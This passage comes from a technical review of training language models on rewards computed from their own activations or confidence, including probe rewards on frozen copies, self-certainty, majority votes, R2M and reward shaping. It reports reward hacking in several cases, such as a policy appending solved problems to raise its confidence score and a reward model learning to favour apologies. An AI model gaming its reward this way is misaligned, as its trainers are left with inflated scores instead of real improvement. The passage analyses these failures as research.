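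A claim can count as resolved without being corrected. One answer said the European Commission blocked a merger of Siemens and Alstom in 2005, but the decision came in 2019. The policy then added that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. Gemini counted this as a successful retraction, although the policy never gave the correct date. The policy also sometimes retracted more than it should have. After inventing details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known US Supreme Court tax case, it wrote that the case didn't seem to exist. Gemini marked this as a failure. In about 3% of answers, a wrong intervention near the beginning derailed the rest of the answer.

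Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final grades, so a style of correction that Gemini wrongly accepts could have earned reward and then counted as success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand during the project, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Using a different grader for the final evaluation would test for it better.

### Did freezing the copy matter?

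RLFR worked with a frozen copy, but none of the training runs Prasad and colleagues report read the rewards from the live policy, so we can't tell whether freezing the copy mattered. Live rewards might have led to the kind of drift that Wong and colleagues saw in their coding runs, or they might have made no difference in 360 steps. The drift Wong and colleagues saw is a reason for concern about live rewards here, but it is a poor substitute for the missing run because they used a penalty for cheating, with a different model and task.

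Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained policy's activations. They repeated the choice among 32 interventions, once with the policy's activations and once with the frozen copy's, without inserting the interventions into the answers. The chosen interventions resolved 55.3% of the caught false claims with the policy's activations and 55.5% with the frozen copy's. A user can therefore run the probes on the trained policy without keeping a second model in memory.

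The test is weaker evidence than it seems that the probes still worked after training. A single intervention from the trained policy, with no selection, resolved 52.2%. Choosing among 32 added only about 3 points, so a probe that had stopped working might have lowered the result by no more than that. On the untrained model, the same procedure raised the success rate from 17% to 31%, so a bad probe would have been much easier to detect there. The test also measures only how the probe ranks interventions for the same claim, so a shift that changed all their scores equally would not affect the result.

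The policy may not have changed enough. On ordinary long answers, the average divergence between the two models' token probabilities was below 0.02 per token. Tsatsos excluded reinforcement learning checkpoints from the main study for the same reason.

It is fair to conclude from the experiment that the policy improved its behaviour under a reward it could have exploited through its text, and that any drift during training did little visible harm to the probes. The experiment can't support the bolder conclusion that Prasad and colleagues draw in a separate announcement, that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. Because the reward was computed from a frozen copy, changing the representations could not increase the policy's reward, so its failure to change them is little evidence of how hard that would have been.

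Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells Silico, a platform for examining and training models, and advertises it in *Build AI models the way you write software* partly as a way to shape a model's behaviour. An individual subscription costs $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Balsam is more cautious in the interview than the RLFR announcement is. He describes the results of training on a model's internals as mixed, with the policy evading the probe in some cases and not in others.

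### The same design on another task

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* applies RLFR's reward to a different problem, in a method called PROPEL. It tests the frozen-copy design against an outcome that a program can check. It isn't an independent replication, because Connor Watts of Goodfire is an author of both papers.

PROPEL trains a policy to write practice tasks of the right difficulty for a second model, the solver. A coding puzzle counts as useful if the solver succeeds on one to three of eight attempts. Running these attempts during training would be slow, so a probe on the frozen copy predicts from the puzzle's text whether it is useful. With a 3-billion-parameter solver, the share of useful puzzles rose from 10.1% to 20.0%, measured by actual solver attempts that were not used to train the policy.

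Training on real attempts instead of the probe gave only 14.0% and used more than twice as many attempts. The probe is a proxy for real attempts, but it may be easier to learn from over a short run because it gives every valid puzzle a graded score, whereas eight attempts give a noisy yes or no. This comparison covered 30 steps, and the probe's advantage could shrink or reverse in a longer run.

The policy also scored well by concentrating on one topic. About 74% of its puzzles were about the order of sorted items, compared with 32% for the starting model's most common topic. The puzzles were still more useful than before, so this was a loss of variety more than a failure of the reward. But a set of puzzles mostly about sorting would still make a poor training course.

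A harder version of the task shows the text route more clearly. Here a 27-billion-parameter model plants bugs in real software for the solver to fix, and the useful bugs are those the solver fixes on some attempts but not all. The probe was weak to begin with, with an AUROC of 0.596. On software that neither the probe nor the policy had met in training, the results were:

| Outcome of the solver's attempts | Starting model | Trained policy |
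|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed every time (too easy) | 72% | 20% |
| Fixed sometimes (useful) | 10% | 20% |
| Never fixed (too hard) | 18% | 61% |

The useful share doubled, but the share of bugs that were too hard more than tripled. The policy had mostly learned to make bugs harder, and the probe evidently couldn't distinguish hard bugs from ones that were too hard. It scored many bugs too high, and drift in the activations it read wasn't the cause, because the frozen copy gave each bug a stable score. The starting model's 10% was only 6 of 61 bugs, and there was only one training run.

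PROPEL also shows that the activations don't have to come from a copy of the policy. In one experiment, it kept the frozen Qwen model, didn't refit the probe, and replaced the policy with Mistral-7B, which comes from a different developer. The share of useful mathematics problems rose from 7.4% to 26.4%, although the problems became less varied. The Qwen model had access only to Mistral's text, so the reward in this case can only have depended on what was in that text. This makes the design more flexible, but it also weakens the idea that such rewards work by using information the policy encodes but doesn't express.

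### What a frozen copy costs

The estimate of $344,064 for rewarding RLFR's first 300 steps with Gemini counts only search fees, at $35 per thousand requests for 32,768 interventions a step. The $3,818 that the probe rewards cost instead is 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 an hour each. (The announcement puts the whole training run at about $2,500, which is hard to square with the paper.)

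Neither figure includes the cost of the probes' labels. Gemini checked nearly 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 interventions, all with web search. At the same price per request, this labeling would cost roughly $58,000. A first run would cost about $62,000 in total, less than a fifth of the Gemini estimate, and later runs could reuse the probes while they stayed accurate. The comparison also assumes that a policy trained on Gemini's grades would need just as many graded interventions. It might need fewer, because Gemini's grades are probably more accurate than the probes'.

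The frozen copy adds a second forward pass, which runs the text through a network once more. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and a training update takes about six. Generating an answer and training on it therefore takes about eight, and a frozen copy of the same size adds two, or a quarter. The added time is usually a smaller fraction, because the policy generates tokens one at a time, while the frozen copy processes the finished text all at once. The pass can also stop at the highest layer the probe uses, which is layer 30 of Gemma's 48 for RLFR's reward probes.

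Memory can be the tighter limit. A frozen copy with twelve billion weights takes up 24 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. LoRA avoids the need to store a separate copy, because switching off its added matrices for one pass gives back the starting model.

If training already uses a KL penalty, the extra pass through the frozen copy may add almost no computation. The reference model already processes every answer to compute its token probabilities, so the software only needs to save the activations at the probe's layer. This works if the reference model has exactly the weights the probe was fitted on, keeps them until training ends, and processes the text the probe expects, in the same format.

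RLFR doesn't meet the middle condition. Every 192 steps, it replaces the KL reference with the current policy, so the penalty limits further change without pulling the policy back to its starting point. Prasad and colleagues therefore keep a third, frozen set of weights for the probes. If they had computed rewards with the KL reference to save memory, the probes would have been applied from step 192 to a model they were not fitted on, and changes in the policy's representations could have begun to affect its score.

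## Rewards that are updated along with the policy

A flaw in a frozen scorer stays exploitable throughout training, and a policy that keeps sampling will probably find it. One remedy is to update the scorer along with the policy. The best evidence for this comes from Intuitor, where a confidence reward failed when it was computed by a frozen copy of the model but kept working when it was computed by the model being trained.

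### How Intuitor rewards confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, train a language model on no reward except its own confidence. Their measure is self-certainty, which averages over tokens how far the model's probabilities are from uniform:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})) = -\frac{1}{|y||V|}\sum_t\sum_{j \in V}\log\big(|V|\,\pi_\theta(j|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

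Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $U$ is the uniform distribution over it. This divergence is separate from the KL penalty, which Intuitor also uses. The score is zero when the model gives every token the same probability, and it has no upper limit.

The inner sum gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so the score depends mostly on how low the probabilities are for the thousands of tokens the model is unlikely to write. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) score 2.08, while (0.5, 0.498, 0.001, 0.001) score 2.42. A model that splits its probability almost evenly between two tokens can therefore count as more certain than one that puts 97% on a single token, even though the first model's entropy is about four times as high.

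Intuitor uses this score in GRPO in place of a verifier's. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with 128 problems per update and seven answers to each. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same model trained on correct answers:

| Training | Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) |
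|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% |
| Self-certainty, 10 updates | 81.1% | 61.8% |
| Self-certainty, 58 updates | 79.2% | 61.2% |
| Correct answers, 10 updates | 75.8% | 59.6% |
| Correct answers, 58 updates | 82.6% | 63.6% |

Training on self-certainty, which uses no labels, improved mathematics performance within ten updates, but performance then fell slightly, while training on correct answers continued to improve it. The later self-certainty updates still helped with programming, which neither model had trained on. Self-certainty raised accuracy on one coding benchmark from 9.3% to 15.3%, compared with 8.5% after training on correct mathematics answers.

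### A fixed scorer against a moving one

To test whether the reward should be updated along with the policy, Zhao and colleagues ran the same training with self-certainty computed either from the fixed base model or from the current policy. They used smaller batches of 224 answers per update. They don't name the model used for this comparison, but their default is Qwen2.5-3B.

With the fixed scorer, the run looked normal until about the 100th update. Then the answers suddenly became much longer and validation accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer the question and then append another problem with its solution. With the live scorer, training stayed stable and this exploit did not appear.

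The exploit works because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens with an average self-certainty of 12, and the policy adds 300 tokens solving an easy problem, which average 18. The overall score rises to 15, although the answer to the actual question hasn't changed.

The average is computed the same way with a live copy, so it isn't obvious why updating the scorer should help. If anything, a policy that often appends solved problems should become more certain while writing them. Perhaps the live copy also becomes more certain about ordinary solutions, so padding raises the score less by comparison. A frozen copy's certainty about an ordinary solution can't rise, so the policy can score higher only by changing the text. Scoring the padded answers with both copies would test this explanation.

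The live reward ran into similar trouble elsewhere in the paper. Before any training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one. Training with live self-certainty made this more common, and the model collapsed at the start of training. Zhao and colleagues stabilized training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem. In the 3B model's prompt, they also included an instruction to stop immediately after the boxed answer. These choices can't explain the difference between the fixed and live scorers if both runs shared them, but they show that a live scorer isn't enough on its own to prevent collapse.

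Zhao and colleagues also found that, after training, self-certainty separated correct from incorrect answers better in the Intuitor policy than in the policy trained on correct answers. This is good evidence that the live reward was still useful at the end of a short run. It doesn't show that the live copy judged the answers better than the frozen copy would have, because the researchers didn't score the same answers with both.

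The stability also depended on leaving out the reading term. When Zhao and colleagues differentiated through self-certainty, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed.

### Confidence rewards that improve and then collapse

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained three Qwen base models with self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards, using the same mathematics problems as Intuitor and similar settings. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below its starting level.

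Their breakdown of one Qwen2.5-3B run on MATH500 explains the early rise:

| Answers | Start | 20 updates | 40 updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct, in the required format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Correct, in the wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All correct | 291 | 289 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, which appears to be the number of wrong answers.) In the first 20 updates the model learned to put its answers in the required box. A grader that accepts only boxed answers would count this as 28 more correct answers, even though the model wasn't solving any more problems than before. In the next 20 updates its real accuracy fell. Much of Intuitor's fast early gain could also come from learning the answer format.

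Zhang and colleagues blame overconfidence for the decline. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a second thought, became about half as common in this model's answers by step 40. This explanation is plausible, but the words could have become rarer as a symptom of worse reasoning rather than its cause.

Different settings partly explain the disagreement with Intuitor. Intuitor held its peak for two passes through the data with Qwen2.5-3B, but its 7B version deteriorated at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and trained well at $1 \times 10^{-6}$. He and colleagues tuned five rewards of this family separately on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Self-certainty was among the slowest to decline, and it did not collapse during one pass through 17,000 problems. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced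 very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Entropy rewards produced repetition. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The formulas suggest why updating the scorer along with the policy does not prevent degenerate output. An entropy reward computed from the live copy is highest for any policy that puts all its probability on one token at each position, whichever tokens those are. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a small model trained on such a reward ended up writing the same character in response to every prompt. A frozen copy would at least give a high reward only to text that the original model found predictable.

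### Majority votes and the number of problems

In majority voting, the policy answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and answers that match it earn a reward of 1. This reward depends on the policy's current output probabilities, so it changes with every update, although it isn't computed directly from activations. In runs by He and colleagues, the reward kept rising while the labels became less accurate.

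They explain the early part of this process as sharpening. With reward 1 for the majority answer and KL coefficient $\beta$, fully optimizing against one round of votes changes the majority answer's probability $p$ according to

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% probability rises to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. Real updates move only part of the way. The policy improves on a question if its most likely answer is right and gets worse if that answer is wrong. In 22 of 25 single-problem runs with an entropy reward, training only strengthened the model's initial preference.

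Sharpening alone, however, would make accuracy plateau. If the policy settled on its initial favourite answer to every question, its final accuracy would equal the share of questions for which that answer was right, which is often higher than its starting accuracy. For accuracy to collapse, the policy must change its favourite answers. He et al. found that collapse depends on the number of training problems. Over 600 updates, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed.

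*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Training on each question pushes the policy toward the answer that was initially most common for that question. But all questions share weights, and some changes to the weights shift every answer the same way, for instance toward a particular number. With $N$ questions, each one receives only $1/N$ of the training, so the policy takes longer to settle on its initially most common answer. Training on every question reinforces the shared change, so its growth doesn't slow down. With enough questions, a small accidental bias has time to grow until it overrides those answers, and the policy gives every question the same answer, with unanimous votes and the maximum reward.

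In a simplified model with two possible answers and three votes per question, the average pull toward the favourite is

$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This pull is strongest, at about 0.096, when $p$ is 79%, and a shared bias grows only while $p$ is below that. In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in when $\lambda^2 N \ln(0.096/F(p))$ exceeds about 2.6, where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared direction affects each question, $N$ is the number of questions, and $p$ is the starting probability of the favourite. With $\lambda = 0.1$, collapse sets in above about 370 questions if favourites start at 60%, and above about 10,000 if they start at 75%. If they start above 79%, collapse does not occur in this model for any number of questions.

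Ding built the theory to explain He and colleagues' result, so its agreement with that result is weak evidence. In a better test, on a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. However, when used to predict the outcomes of individual runs from the starting network, the theory did no better than always predicting collapse.

The instability comes from updating the labels. If the labels in the same simplified model stay fixed at the starting model's favourites, the pull toward each label is $p(1-p)$. This pull gets stronger when a shared bias pushes a question back toward 50% and weaker when the bias pushes it toward its label. Together, these effects shrink the bias from the start. However, any wrong favourite stays in the labels for the whole run.

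A reward from the current policy can also remain useful if the policy finds it easier to check answers than to produce them. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, the puzzle on which the correctness probe failed, and asked the policy itself whether each of its equations was right. The accuracy of its answers dipped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true performance kept rising. Checking a finished equation takes only arithmetic, whereas the probe used activations from before the final equation appeared. The method was sensitive to prompt wording, and the 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

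### R2M: a reward model that reads the policy

Huang and colleagues designed R2M for tasks without such a check, such as writing helpful replies. R2M starts from an ordinary reward model, fitted to people's preferences, and gives it access to the policy's current activations. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the software saves its last-layer hidden states $h$ for every token.
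2. The separate reward model reads the same text and produces one vector, $H$, at the final token. A conventional reward model would turn $H$ straight into a score.
3. A cross-attention block uses $H$ to decide which of the policy's hidden states matter, and combines them into a new vector, $\hat H = \mathrm{softmax}(qk^\top/\sqrt{d})\,vW_o$. The query $q$ comes from $H$, the keys $k$ and values $v$ come from $h$, $d$ is the width of the block and $W_o$ is a learned matrix.
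4. The software mixes the two vectors, and the scoring head turns the mixture into a reward.
5. The policy updates on these rewards.
6. In each group, the highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. The attention block and the scoring head train on these pairs, using the policy's refreshed hidden states. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

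The mixture at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$(1-\omega_t)\hat H + \omega_t H, \qquad \omega_t = \max\big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(\pi t/T),\ \Omega\big)$$

The policy's hidden states therefore have no weight at the start, when the attention block hasn't yet learned to use them. With $\Omega$ at 0.7 or 0.6, their weight reaches 30% or 40% just over a third of the way through training and then stays there. Most of the mixture always comes from the reward model's own representation of the text, so R2M is a much milder test of live activations than a probe that uses only those activations.

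The main comparison is with RLOO, which resembles GRPO but compares each answer's score with the average of the others in its group. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges chat answers against reference answers, adding R2M raised the win rate by 5.2 points for a 3B Qwen model and 8.0 points for an 8B Llama model. On TL;DR, which tests summaries of forum posts, the gain was 6.3 points. The ablations show where the gains come from:

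| Reward used with RLOO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (Llama) | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed reward model | 30.2% | 75.3% |
| Head retrained on its own labels, no policy activations | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| R2M with untrained attention block and head | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M with random noise instead of activations | 26.4% | not tested |
| Full R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

Without training, R2M performs worse than not using it at all, and about as badly as a version that reads noise, because the readout hasn't learned to interpret live activations. Retraining the head on its own labels slightly improved results on chat but clearly worsened them on summaries, so most of R2M's advantage seems to depend on the hidden states.

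The experiments don't show whether the hidden states have to come from the *current* policy, because they omit the obvious control of feeding R2M the starting policy's hidden states and training everything else in the same way. A second language model's representation of the text might help a reward model whether or not that second model is up to date. Huang and colleagues also prove a lower upper bound on the error of R2M than on the error of a fixed reward model. However, the proof assumes that the combined representation already points partly toward an ideal one, and a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

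### When a reward model labels its own training data

R2M needs no new human labels because it builds its preference pairs from its own scores, so a mistake can reinforce itself. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, so the policy apologised constantly. If R2M made the same mistake, the apologetic answer would score highest, become the preferred answer in the next pair, and train the reward model to score apologies even higher.

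The hidden states don't solve this problem. Huang and colleagues show that answers that exploit a reward differ from normal answers in the policy's activations, with an average similarity of 0.45 between the two types and 0.67 to 0.75 within each. A readout could use that difference to tell the types apart, but it needs labels to learn which type to prefer, and here the labels come from the same scores that may have been exploited.

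R2M also adds a loss term that favours groups in which one answer stands out. Huang and colleagues argue that random errors in the scores cancel out over many groups. A consistent bias in the scores, such as one towards answers that apologise, wouldn't cancel out.

The best evidence that self-labelling didn't go wrong is a test on 1,024 preference pairs that weren't used in R2M's updates. The original reward model agreed with the dataset's labels 72.3% of the time. After training, R2M agreed 77.4% or 78.6% of the time, depending on the policy. Self-labels can improve a scorer because the best and worst of eight answers are usually easier to tell apart than two random ones. Most of the labels are therefore probably right, and what the readout learns carries over to harder pairs. However, the test used stored answers, and an error that matters for training would show up in the answers the policy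 writes late in the run. The chat runs also lasted only about 100 steps.

How much would outside labels change? Suppose the reward model prefers the wrong answer on some kind of pair by a gap of $\Delta$. Its own label pushes the gap wider with a force of $\sigma(-\Delta)$, and a correct outside label pushes it back with a force of $\sigma(\Delta)$. If outside labels make up a share $\rho$ of the labels on such pairs, the two forces balance at

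$$\Delta = \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

With 10% correct outside labels, the gap settles at about 2.2 instead of growing without limit, but the reward model still prefers the wrong answer. To reverse the preference, outside labels need more than half of the total weight on pairs of that kind. A small number of outside labels would be better used to find the kinds of pairs where the reward model is wrong, so that its own labels can be dropped there.

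Finding them can take few labels. R2M's chat runs produced about 6,400 pairs, so checking one in twenty would take 320 labels and estimate overall agreement to within about 5 percentage points. The checks should be spread over the whole run and focus on common features of the winning answers.

Outside labels may work best after a short phase of training on confidence rewards alone. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on self-certainty for one pass through the data and then on correct answers for another. The model reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correct answers. Averaging the two kinds of advantage throughout one pass gave 63.2%.

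### Lagged copies

A lagged copy, refreshed at intervals or by slow averaging of weights, sits between the frozen and live designs. With averaging, the copy's weights change after each update of the policy:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta$$

With $\alpha = 0.99$, the copy trails a steadily changing policy by about 100 updates. A copy refreshed every 100 updates is about 50 updates old on average.

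*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses weight averaging to make majority votes more stable. A slowly updated teacher answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label for the policy. In one version, the teacher answers a rephrased question, so an answer that depends on the exact wording is less likely to become the label. According to *Co-rewarding*, the slow teacher prevents collapse because a sudden change in the policy doesn't immediately change the labels.

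With periodic refreshing, the same text always gets the same score between refreshes, as it would with a frozen copy, so the policy cannot raise its score by changing its representations alone. But at each refresh, all the accumulated drift affects the score at once, and a fitted probe may need refitting. Weight averaging avoids this jump, but the score is never quite fixed. It also produces a network whose weights the policy has never had, so a probe fitted to the policy's activations may not work well on it. Confidence rewards and majority votes avoid this problem because they have no fitted readout.

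A longer lag between the policy and its scorer gives the policy more time to find and exploit a flaw in the nearly fixed scorer, but shortening the lag means the policy's own mistakes come back as rewards sooner. Intuitor's fixed scorer failed after about 100 updates. Refreshing it more often than that would help only if the new copy scored the exploit lower, and a newer copy could easily assign just as much certainty to an appended solved problem.

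Delay slows a self-reinforcing error but doesn't stop it, and the Countdown policies collapsed even with a lagged copy. Suppose an error in a live score grows by 5% of its current size at each update, so that it doubles in about 14 updates. If the growth depends instead on the size of the error 100 updates ago, the long-run growth rate $g$ satisfies $g = 0.05\,e^{-100g}$. The error then grows by about 1.3% per update and doubles every 52 updates, so the same collapse takes roughly four times as long.

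That extra time is useful only if someone checks the run. A refresh is a convenient time to check, because the old and new copies are both in memory and can score the same batch of answers. If an independent check of a few answers shows that the new scores are worse, the trainer can keep the old copy.

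## Shaping terms and exploration bonuses computed from learned features

An error in an internal score can change which behaviour earns the most reward, whether the scorer stays frozen or changes with the policy. Reward shaping is meant to prevent this by adding a term to the task's own reward that speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best. If a term computed from hidden states had this property, drift might slow training, but it couldn't change the best behaviour.

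Careless shaping can teach the wrong behavior. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, because it earned reward for moving towards the destination and received no penalty for moving away.

### Why a fixed potential leaves the best policy unchanged

Shaping theory deals with tasks that take many steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action and moves to a new state $s'$. A reward that arrives $i$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^i$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and each action adds one token.

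In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that a trainer can safely add a shaping term of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number. Usually it is a guess at how promising the state is, so the agent gains by moving to a better state and pays by moving back. Over $N$ steps the shaping terms add up to

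$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and last appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so the two terms cancel. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded potentials, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to zero. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's total by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. With $\gamma = 1$, a cyclist who rides in a circle back to the starting state receives a total shaping reward of zero.

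The proof also shows that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in some task, unless one knows more about the task.

This guarantee holds even if the potential is poor. A misleading potential can make learning much slower, but it can't change what the agent should eventually learn.

### Potentials that change during training

A potential computed from a live copy changes at every update. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that this alone does no harm. They write the potential as $\Phi(s,t)$, where $t$ is the time at which the agent arrived in the state, and the shaping term as

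$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

The terms still cancel, because the number the agent gains on arrival is the number it loses on departure.

One experiment tested shaping with a changing potential in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, the software drew a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the potential never settled. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Over 100 repeats of 1,000 episodes, agents in both versions learned the 41-step route, although they took longer than agents without shaping. Some researchers had previously thought that an agent couldn't settle on a policy until its reward had settled.

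For a simple learner that keeps a table of values, a fixed potential is equivalent to better starting values, but a moving potential has no such equivalent because it can include information discovered during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a moving potential and keeps improving it throughout training.

The cancellation fails if the software uses two different potentials for the same state. Suppose the software adds a potential of 2 when an agent arrives in a state, an update then raises that potential to 5, and the software subtracts 5 when the agent leaves. With $\gamma = 1$, the remaining −3 penalizes every route through that state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns about such mismatches in systems that store old experience and rescore it later. They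 could also arise in language-model training if the weights change while the model is partway through an answer.

### The condition on the final state

Devlin and Kudenko's proof sums rewards over infinitely many steps, so it has no final state. A language model's answer ends at some step $N$, so the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the total reward.

Suppose two responses to the same prompt have base rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and $\gamma = 1$. If their final potentials are 0 and 0.5, their totals are 1.0 and 1.3, leaving out the $-\Phi(s_0)$ they share, so the worse response scores higher. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the totals to 1.0 and 0.8.

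*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a similar example with two goals. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent prefers the zero-reward goal whenever $1000\gamma > 100 + 10\gamma$, which holds for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1.

The correct fix is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The shaping term on the last step then cancels whatever the agent has gained from rising potentials or lost from falling ones. This also applies to potentials that change over time and to episodes that stop because of a time limit, including language model answers cut off at the maximum length. An earlier proposal was to drop the shaping term on the last step, but that only moves the problem back one state, since the potentials just before the end can differ in the same way.

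### What exact shaping does for a language model

If a trainer follows all these rules, scores each finished answer with one set of weights $\theta$, and uses $\gamma = 1$, the shaping terms add up to $-\Phi_\theta(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. If GRPO also gives each answer a single total reward, every answer in the group gets the same extra amount, which cancels, so the shaping has no effect.

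It can help only if training gives different tokens different credit. A common way to do that is to credit each token with the rewards that come after it. For a token written after the partial answer $s_t$, those rewards add up to

$$r(x,y) - \Phi_\theta(s_t)$$

The potential has become a baseline for each token. If it estimates the chance of success, a token after a partial answer with a 90% chance gets −0.9 when the answer fails, and a token after one with a 20% chance gets 0.8 when the answer succeeds. A good estimate makes the updates less noisy. Since the baseline depends only on text before the token, it doesn't change the expected policy-gradient update, however much the representations have drifted. This is probably the safest way to use a live probe in training, but it adds no incentive beyond the outside reward.

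Bahrpeyma cautions that a potential that depends on the learner's own internals does not necessarily preserve the best policy in the original task. The two-part gradient shows why. The full objective contains $-\Phi_\theta(x)$, so changing the weights to lower the prompt's potential can raise the objective without changing the answers. Ordinary policy gradient does not directly push the potential down, but differentiating through it would.

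### MeRLa: a learned shaping term on hidden states

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published by Yunpeng Chu in July 2026, applies shaping to a language model's hidden states in a method called MeRLa. A small network takes a vector $h_x$ for the prompt, a vector $h_y$ for the response and their difference, all from the model's second-to-last layer, and produces one number. Training then uses the reward

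$$\hat R(x,y) = R_{\text{base}}(x,y) + 0.3\,\Phi(x,y)$$

where $R_{\text{base}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model. MeRLa trains the shaping network beforehand, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers from 64 kinds of task, and then fixes its weights. Part of the training loss pushes $\Phi$ towards a sum of potential differences over the tokens of the answer:

$$\Phi(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\big[\gamma\varphi(x,y_{\le t}) - \varphi(x,y_{<t})\big]$$

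The paper's proof that this form guarantees the same best policy is flawed. The sum of the shaping terms depends only on the initial and final states, and the paper concludes from this that the sum doesn't depend on the policy. But the final state is the prompt followed by the finished response, and the policy chooses the response. With $\gamma = 1$ the sum is $\varphi(x,y) - \varphi(x)$, and nothing in the method sets $\varphi(x,y)$ to zero.

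In fact the constraint excludes nothing. Take any score for finished responses, however biased, let $\varphi$ equal that score on finished responses and zero on unfinished ones, and the score has the required form. The paper reports that $\Phi$ ended up very close to this form, with a loss of 0.0034, but that is no evidence of safety. (With $\gamma$ below 1 the sum as written doesn't even cancel, because it leaves out the discounting of later steps. Each extra token then adds a little to the score or takes a little away.)

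If MeRLa's reported gains over plain GRPO are real, they also imply that $\Phi$ changes which responses score highest. MeRLa uses GRPO with one reward per response, so a shaping term with a final potential of zero would have cancelled out. The change may well be useful, since $\Phi$ is trained to help rank preferred answers above rejected ones. But it makes $\Phi$ a second reward model that takes hidden states as input, and the policy can exploit it like any other reward model.

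### Frozen and live encoders in MeRLa

Because $\Phi$ can change the ranking, it matters whether its inputs drift. MeRLa reads them from a frozen copy, and the paper supports this with a bound. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. If $h^{(0)}$ is the frozen copy's vector for a text and $h^{(t)}$ the live copy's at step $t$, then

$$|\Phi(h^{(t)}) - \Phi(h^{(0)})| \le L\,\|h^{(t)} - h^{(0)}\|$$

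The right-hand side is zero with a frozen copy, and with a live copy it limits how much drift can change $\Phi$. If $L = 1$ and the vectors have moved by 0.5, each response's $\Phi$ can change by up to 0.5, which changes the total reward by up to 0.15. Two responses can move in opposite directions, so drift could reverse their order if their rewards were less than 0.3 apart. The bound does not cover the text route, because it compares scores for the same text.

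In the paper's experiment, the variance of the shaping score over 1,000 training steps was 0.002 with the frozen copy and 0.087 with the live one. The live score's standard deviation was about 0.29. After multiplying by 0.3, it moved the total reward by about 0.09, roughly a ninth of the base reward model's standard deviation of 0.80 on a held-out set. Some of this movement may come from changes in the responses, because the frozen copy's scores also varied, even though it always gives the same text the same score. GRPO would have cancelled any part of the movement that was shared by responses to the same prompt. The variance is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the drift did.

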